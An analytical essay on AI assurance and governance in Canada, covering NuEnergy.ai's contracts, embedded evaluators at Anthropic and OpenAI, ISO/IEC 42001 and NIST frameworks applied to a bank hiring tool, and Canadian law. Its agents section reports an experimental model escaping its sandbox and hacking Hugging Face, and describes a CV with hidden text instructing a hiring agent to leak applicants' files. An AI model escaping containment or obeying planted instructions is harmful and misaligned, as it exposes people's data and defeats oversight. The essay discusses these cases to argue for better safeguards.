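In June 2024 NuEnergy.ai announced a contract with Employment and Social Development Canada, the federal department that runs the main benefit programmes. The contract was for Benefits Delivery Modernization, a project to put Old Age Security, Employment Insurance and the Canada Pension Plan on a single platform. According to the company's *NuEnergy contracts as the third-party assessor of AI* (2024), the purchase included "third-party AI assessment expertise and tools", online education, methods for updating policy, specific guardrails, metrics on the Machine Trust Platform, continuous monitoring and recommendations for reducing risk.

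The company was to help the department define its guardrails and then guide the assessment against them. Bhargava described the role as that of an independent assessor "of the AI vendor community". This is the more defensible kind of independence, because the department was the buyer and would bear the consequences of a bad product. The announcement gives no price, names no AI system for assessment and contains no commitment to publish the findings. Much of it is about testing the platform itself, even though the company had finished the federal testing programme the year before.

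York Regional Police, which serves 1.2 million people north of Toronto, bought a narrower service that December. *NuEnergy.ai partners with York Regional Police on AI governance and education project* describes custom education, a review of the force's AI inventory and help with policy. It does not mention a trust score or an assessment of any particular tool. The inventory review may have been the most useful part, since police forces had found out late that their officers were using Clearview AI. The police chief, Jim MacSween, said in the announcement that the force was "now better equipped" to use AI. That assessment was generous, since the company was only then announcing the partnership.

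Both contracts look more like consulting than auditing. A client that is new to AI probably needs consulting more than an audit, but the public should not treat a consultant's satisfaction with its client as an independent finding.

### What auditors and AI evaluators may do

Financial auditors face a similar conflict, and legislators have limited what they may sell. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars a firm from keeping a listed company's books, designing its financial information systems or performing management functions for it while auditing it, because the firm would then be checking its own work. The company still pays the auditor, but a committee of independent directors hires it, the company cannot choose the accounting standards, and a public body inspects audit firms.

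These rules do not cover AI assessments, so NuEnergy.ai breaks none of them. If similar rules did apply, the company could write a department's guardrails or judge them independently, but not both. Splitting the work would cost more, and the second firm would need time to learn what the first already knew. That is a drawback for a small organisation, which might sensibly buy the combined service and not call the result independent.

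The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI offered outside evaluators a different arrangement in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the principle that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, and agreed that METR would publish its results. Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported.

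METR used its freedom almost immediately. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That freedom also had clear limits. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Readers know about the redactions only because METR had kept the right to disclose them.

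OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, was to place six people in the company for four months and publish two reports. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

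Critics found these arrangements too weak. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had narrow scopes and could not read OpenAI's internal messages. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, even before METR's team moved in, that its staff had social ties to Anthropic that would disqualify a financial auditor, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had also published the areas it wanted assessors to test, so NuEnergy.ai is not alone in letting the client shape the questions.

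Mowshowitz thought that the work of another OpenAI assessor, Goodfire, looked a lot like contract work, because its main audience was OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire's work is also the closest match to what NuEnergy.ai sold in 2024, which was expert help that may well make a client's AI safer but whose findings go mainly to the client. A Canadian department could easily adopt the better terms. It could let its assessor publish each score with the weights and minimums behind it, and say publicly whenever the department withheld something important.

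## Standards, law and what boards do, 2023 to 2026

A client that works from a published standard has less freedom to leave out awkward questions. Two have become common reference points since 2023: ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) from the US standards institute NIST. Bhargava does not appear to have named either in public. Soon after the RCMP launch he told Ottawa Business Journal that his company had been "scouring the world for standards and frameworks", but the company's announcements name only Canadian ones. Either ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI RMF would still give an organisation the policy and framework he says it needs.

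### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard, so its requirements apply to how an organisation runs its AI work, not to any one model. Suppose the bank with the loan model also receives 20,000 job applications a year and buys a tool that ranks applicants from their CVs. Recruiters interview only the applicants the tool selects.

The bank first decides which departments and AI systems its management system will cover. Top management, usually the executives, then issues an AI policy, provides money and staff, and makes someone responsible for each task. The head of recruitment, for example, might be responsible for the hiring tool. A separate standard from 2022, ISO/IEC 38507, covers the board's role, so a company could in principle earn a certificate while its directors hardly discussed AI, which would fall short of what Bhargava asks for.

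The bank must do both a risk assessment and an impact assessment. In the risk assessment, it lists what could threaten its own aims, such as a discrimination claim or a supplier's bankruptcy, rates the likelihood and consequences of each, and decides what to do about it. The impact assessment covers the consequences for other people, including those of foreseeable misuse. For example, the tool might rank a woman low because she spent three years at home with her children. Losing one applicant would barely affect the bank, so it could easily overlook her if it did only the risk assessment.

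The bank then goes through the 38 controls listed in an annex to the standard and has to justify each one it adopts or leaves out. For the hiring tool, it would probably need to check the quality of the data, keep logs, tell applicants about the tool, and agree with the supplier on who is responsible for what. At planned intervals, internal auditors, who do not run the tool themselves, check whether staff follow the rules. Top management reviews the auditors' findings, and staff must correct any failures and their causes.

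Certification is optional. An outside auditor reads the documents, then checks whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

### The NIST framework

NIST published its framework in January 2023. It is free and voluntary, and it sets out 72 desired outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. The health-data company IQVIA (2024) points out that it has no formal conformance option, so the bank could follow it but could not be certified.

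*Govern* applies across the organisation. The bank keeps an inventory of its AI systems, assigns responsibility for them, and sets rules for suppliers and for retiring old systems. To *map* the hiring tool, staff establish what it is for, whom it affects and whether the bank should use it. They might find that the supplier built it from data on office workers' careers, while most of the bank's applicants want jobs in branches.

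They *measure* it by running tests. If 11,000 men and 9,000 women apply, and the tool puts forward 3,300 of the men (30%) and 1,890 of the women (21%), the women's rate is 70% of the men's. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 80% as a warning sign in hiring, and the bank could borrow that threshold, since neither standard supplies one. A low ratio is a good reason to look for the cause, though it does not prove discrimination.

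NIST also asks organisations to document the risks they cannot measure, which usefully corrects Bhargava's slogan about measurement. The bank will never know how well the people it rejected would have done the job, but it can still manage the risk of rejecting good applicants by having recruiters read some of the rejected applications.

To *manage* the tool, the bank decides whether to keep using it, fixes what it can, and makes sure somebody can switch it off. The bank could report its work under either standard to the board on a single page, shown here with invented entries.

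| Item | Entry for the hiring tool | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST AI RMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and purpose | Head of recruitment; ranks applicants for branch jobs | Leadership | Govern, map |
| People at risk | Applicants with career breaks | Impact assessment | Map |
| Test result | Women's rate is 70% of men's; the bank's minimum is 80% | Risk assessment | Measure |
| Action | Supplier to stop penalising career breaks; recruiters to read 5% of rejections, about 740 applications | Controls | Manage |
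| Audit finding | Two recruiters did not know how to overrule the tool | Internal audit | Govern |
| Decision needed | Continue, restrict or suspend | Management review | Manage |

Governance advisers recommend something similar. EqualAI's *AI Governance Playbook for Boards* (2026) advises directors to focus on how management "identifies, mitigates, and reports risks". Fortune (2026) advises executives to expect four early results from an AI governance committee: a clear scope, a full inventory of the AI in use, an honest account of the gaps in existing policies, and regular updates for executives and the board. The page on the hiring tool would be one of those updates.

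### What a certificate proves

Certification offers "independent validation that the management system operates within its defined scope", according to KPMG (2026), which sells advice on the standard and holds a certificate itself. That claim is accurate and rather modest, since a certificate shows that an organisation has a process for managing AI and follows it, but its hiring tool could still be unfair or unsafe.

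If the bank had set its minimum ratio at 65% instead of 80%, the tool would pass with no change to how it treats women. The bank could still earn its certificate if it had given reasons for the figure and followed its own procedure. The outside auditor may look at the bias test records but does not have to repeat the test.

The certification company DNV has certified Tundra Technical Solutions, a recruitment business and DNV's first client in Canada to meet the standard. The company describes the standard as covering the "process governance" of AI systems, so an employer that hires through a certified recruiter should ask whether the certificate covers the software that ranks applicants, and ask separately for the test results.

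A working process is still worth having. The RCMP's auditors found that it had no force-wide way of assessing new technology, and an ISO/IEC 42001 audit would have revealed this quickly.

### Canadian law after the failed AI bill

In June 2022 the federal government tried to make some of this compulsory by introducing the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm and biased output and monitor the results, or face fines. The government later proposed to include hiring systems in this category. The bill died in January 2025, when prorogation ended the parliamentary session, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-36*.

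Meanwhile, in September 2023, the industry department had issued a voluntary code for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Signatories commit to outcomes that include accountability and human oversight. Bhargava applauded the code and within weeks was selling reviews of how well companies followed it. In *NuEnergy.ai announces Independent Review Service of AI Codes of Conduct* (2023), he said his company's trust index could "independently score each company's progress". But signatories did not have to buy a review, and the code set no penalty for a bad score. The code may also not cover a tool that only ranks CVs.

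The current federal policy is a strategy called "AI for All", published in June 2026. In it, the government promises to update privacy law, introduce online safety laws and invest in standards and certification programmes for trustworthy AI products, according to the law firm Torys (2026). The strategy also renews funding for the Standards Council of Canada to develop AI testing and certification, according to the accountants' body CPA Ontario. It does not revive the idea of a general AI statute.

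Bill C-36, a privacy bill that the Government of Canada (2026) introduced on 15 June, matters most for the bank. It contains no equivalent of the failed AI act, according to the law firm WeirFoulds. But it would require organisations to explain automated predictions, recommendations or decisions that could have "a legal or similarly significant effect" on someone. This requirement would probably cover the hiring tool, because federal privacy law already protects people who apply for jobs at banks. The bank would also have to describe its use of such systems in its public privacy policy.

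A new regulator would enforce the law. The law firm Gowling WLG says penalties could reach $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and $25 million or 5% for certain offences. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, promised "a regulator with teeth" and "billions of dollars in fines" in BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator* (2026). At 3%, a fine of $1 billion would require revenue of more than $33 billion, so fines that large would apply to the largest technology companies, not most employers.

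The bill had not become law when Solomon spoke in mid-September. It is the third attempt in six years to reform this part of privacy law, and the previous two died before Parliament could pass them, according to the law firm Fasken (2026). Some provincial rules already apply. Since January 2026, for example, Ontario has required provincially regulated employers with at least 25 staff to disclose in public job postings any use of AI to screen applicants.

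### Whether weak law helps Bhargava's case

Bhargava told EP&T Magazine in 2020 that legislation "is often required", and his advice was about what to do until it arrives. Events have supported that advice, since a board that decided in June 2022 to wait for Bill C-27 would still have no federal AI statute to follow more than four years later. The law firm Miller Thomson says the wait for a rulebook "just got longer", and warns businesses not to conclude that they have nothing to do.

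Starting early also has practical benefits. If the bank already records why the tool ranked each applicant as it did, it could meet an explanation duty cheaply. Another law firm, BLG (2026), says that certification schemes that start as voluntary often become baseline expectations in regulated procurement. These firms earn money when clients prepare for new rules, but the advice is sensible.

Weak law cannot keep a reluctant organisation to its promises. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* concludes that Canada's voluntary mechanisms may hold while the government and public are watching but "may give way when commercial and market pressures rise". If the bank suspended the tool, recruiters would have to read all 20,000 applications themselves. A manager in the busiest hiring month could easily decide that a ratio of 70% was good enough, and outsiders might never ask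 about it.

The European Union gives companies a stronger reason to sign its code for general-purpose AI. The French AI news site ActuIA explains that signatories are presumed to comply with the matching duties in the AI Act, while other companies must prove compliance in more burdensome ways. Canada's approach relies on reputation and the market, which ActuIA thinks can work in concentrated and exposed sectors. A big bank fits that description, unlike a small, little-known recruitment agency.

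Witnesses before parliamentary committees have disagreed about how much new law Canada needs. One, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, said that many existing measures are voluntary and that "oversight and compliance mechanisms are lacking". Another, in a transcript from Government of Canada Publications, pointed out that existing laws also apply to AI and warned against "panic-driven policies". Both can be right, because human rights law already forbids the bank to discriminate against women, but a rejected applicant who never learns that software ranked her is unlikely to bring a complaint. This weakness in the law is a good reason for a careful board to act early, but legislators should not treat it as a reason to leave the matter to boards.

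### How many boards oversee AI

On the available figures, board oversight of AI appears to be growing quickly from a low base. The number of S&P 500 companies that formally assign AI oversight to a board committee more than tripled in 2025, according to PostQuantum, a security publication. It also reports that nearly half of the Fortune 100 now mention AI expertise when they describe their directors' qualifications. Smaller companies may be well behind these large American ones.

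In Canada, 45% of the chief executives surveyed by PwC Canada (2026) said their organisations had formalised responsible AI and risk processes. PwC published the figure while launching a certification service for ISO/IEC 42001, so it had an interest in showing that many companies still need help. The executives were also describing their own organisations, and a "formalised process" could mean anything from a two-page policy to regular testing.

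None of these numbers shows that boards with a framework have fewer AI failures. A committee may have AI in its charter and discuss it for ten minutes a year. Incident counts would not be reliable evidence either, because a good framework makes people report more. If the bank tells rejected applicants how to appeal, complaints might rise from two a year to forty even as the tool's decisions improve. Companies that adopt frameworks also tend to be large and to use a lot of AI, which gives them more opportunities to fail.

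A large employer could produce better evidence at little extra cost by introducing the framework in half of its regional offices, chosen at random, and in the rest a year later. During that year, an outside team would review a sample of hiring decisions from every office using the same criteria. If the offices with the framework made fewer unjustified rejections, that would be some evidence in its favour. Without such comparisons, the case for frameworks rests mostly on reasoning and on examples such as Clearview AI.

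### AI agents

Bhargava's usual concerns are bias, privacy, transparency and drift. These suit a tool that gives a person a score to act on, but an AI agent can itself open files, send messages, run programs and log in to other systems.

In 2026 an experimental OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, and hacked into a system at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Just Security treats the basic facts as undisputed, though many questions remain. It adds that Anthropic reported a similar escape less than two weeks later.

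A bias test would have been irrelevant to this incident. Monitoring for drift would probably not have helped either, because a model can break into another system in its first week with no change in its performance. A privacy review normally covers the data an organisation gives a model, but the danger here came from what the model could reach. The useful questions were about security: whether the sandbox had a route to the internet, which passwords the model could find, and whether someone who could cut it off was watching.

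Timing is also a problem for Bhargava's advice. He wants guardrails in place before an organisation deploys its AI, and the federal directive exempts systems in test environments, but this model did its damage during a test. Agents of this kind need their first guardrails before testing starts. An inventory of its own AI would not have protected Hugging Face, because the model belonged to somebody else.

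Both standards allow for these questions. The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 extends to people outside the organisation, and NIST's framework covers security and the means to shut a system down. But a board could follow either one and still get a report that omits what an agent is allowed to do. The Cloud Security Alliance describes AIUC-1, a framework for agents that builds on both standards and adds technical testing. In February 2026 Austin Mayron, acting director of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, presented the centre's work on voluntary standards for agents, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026). NuEnergy.ai's platform could include such standards too, since the company's announcement of the code review says that clients can configure it to add others.

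Suppose the bank replaces its hiring tool with an agent that reads CVs, emails applicants and books interviews. One applicant hides a line of white text in a CV telling the agent to send every other applicant's file to an outside address, and the agent might obey. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, told MPs that even without an attack, an agent working for someone will often share data with a third party unintentionally (openparliament.ca).

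The agent could have a perfect bias score and still leak 20,000 CVs. The bank would be much safer if the agent could open only one application at a time and email only that applicant. The board's page would then need three more entries: what the agent may do without a person's approval, how often the system blocked it from doing anything else, and how long staff took to stop it in the last drill.
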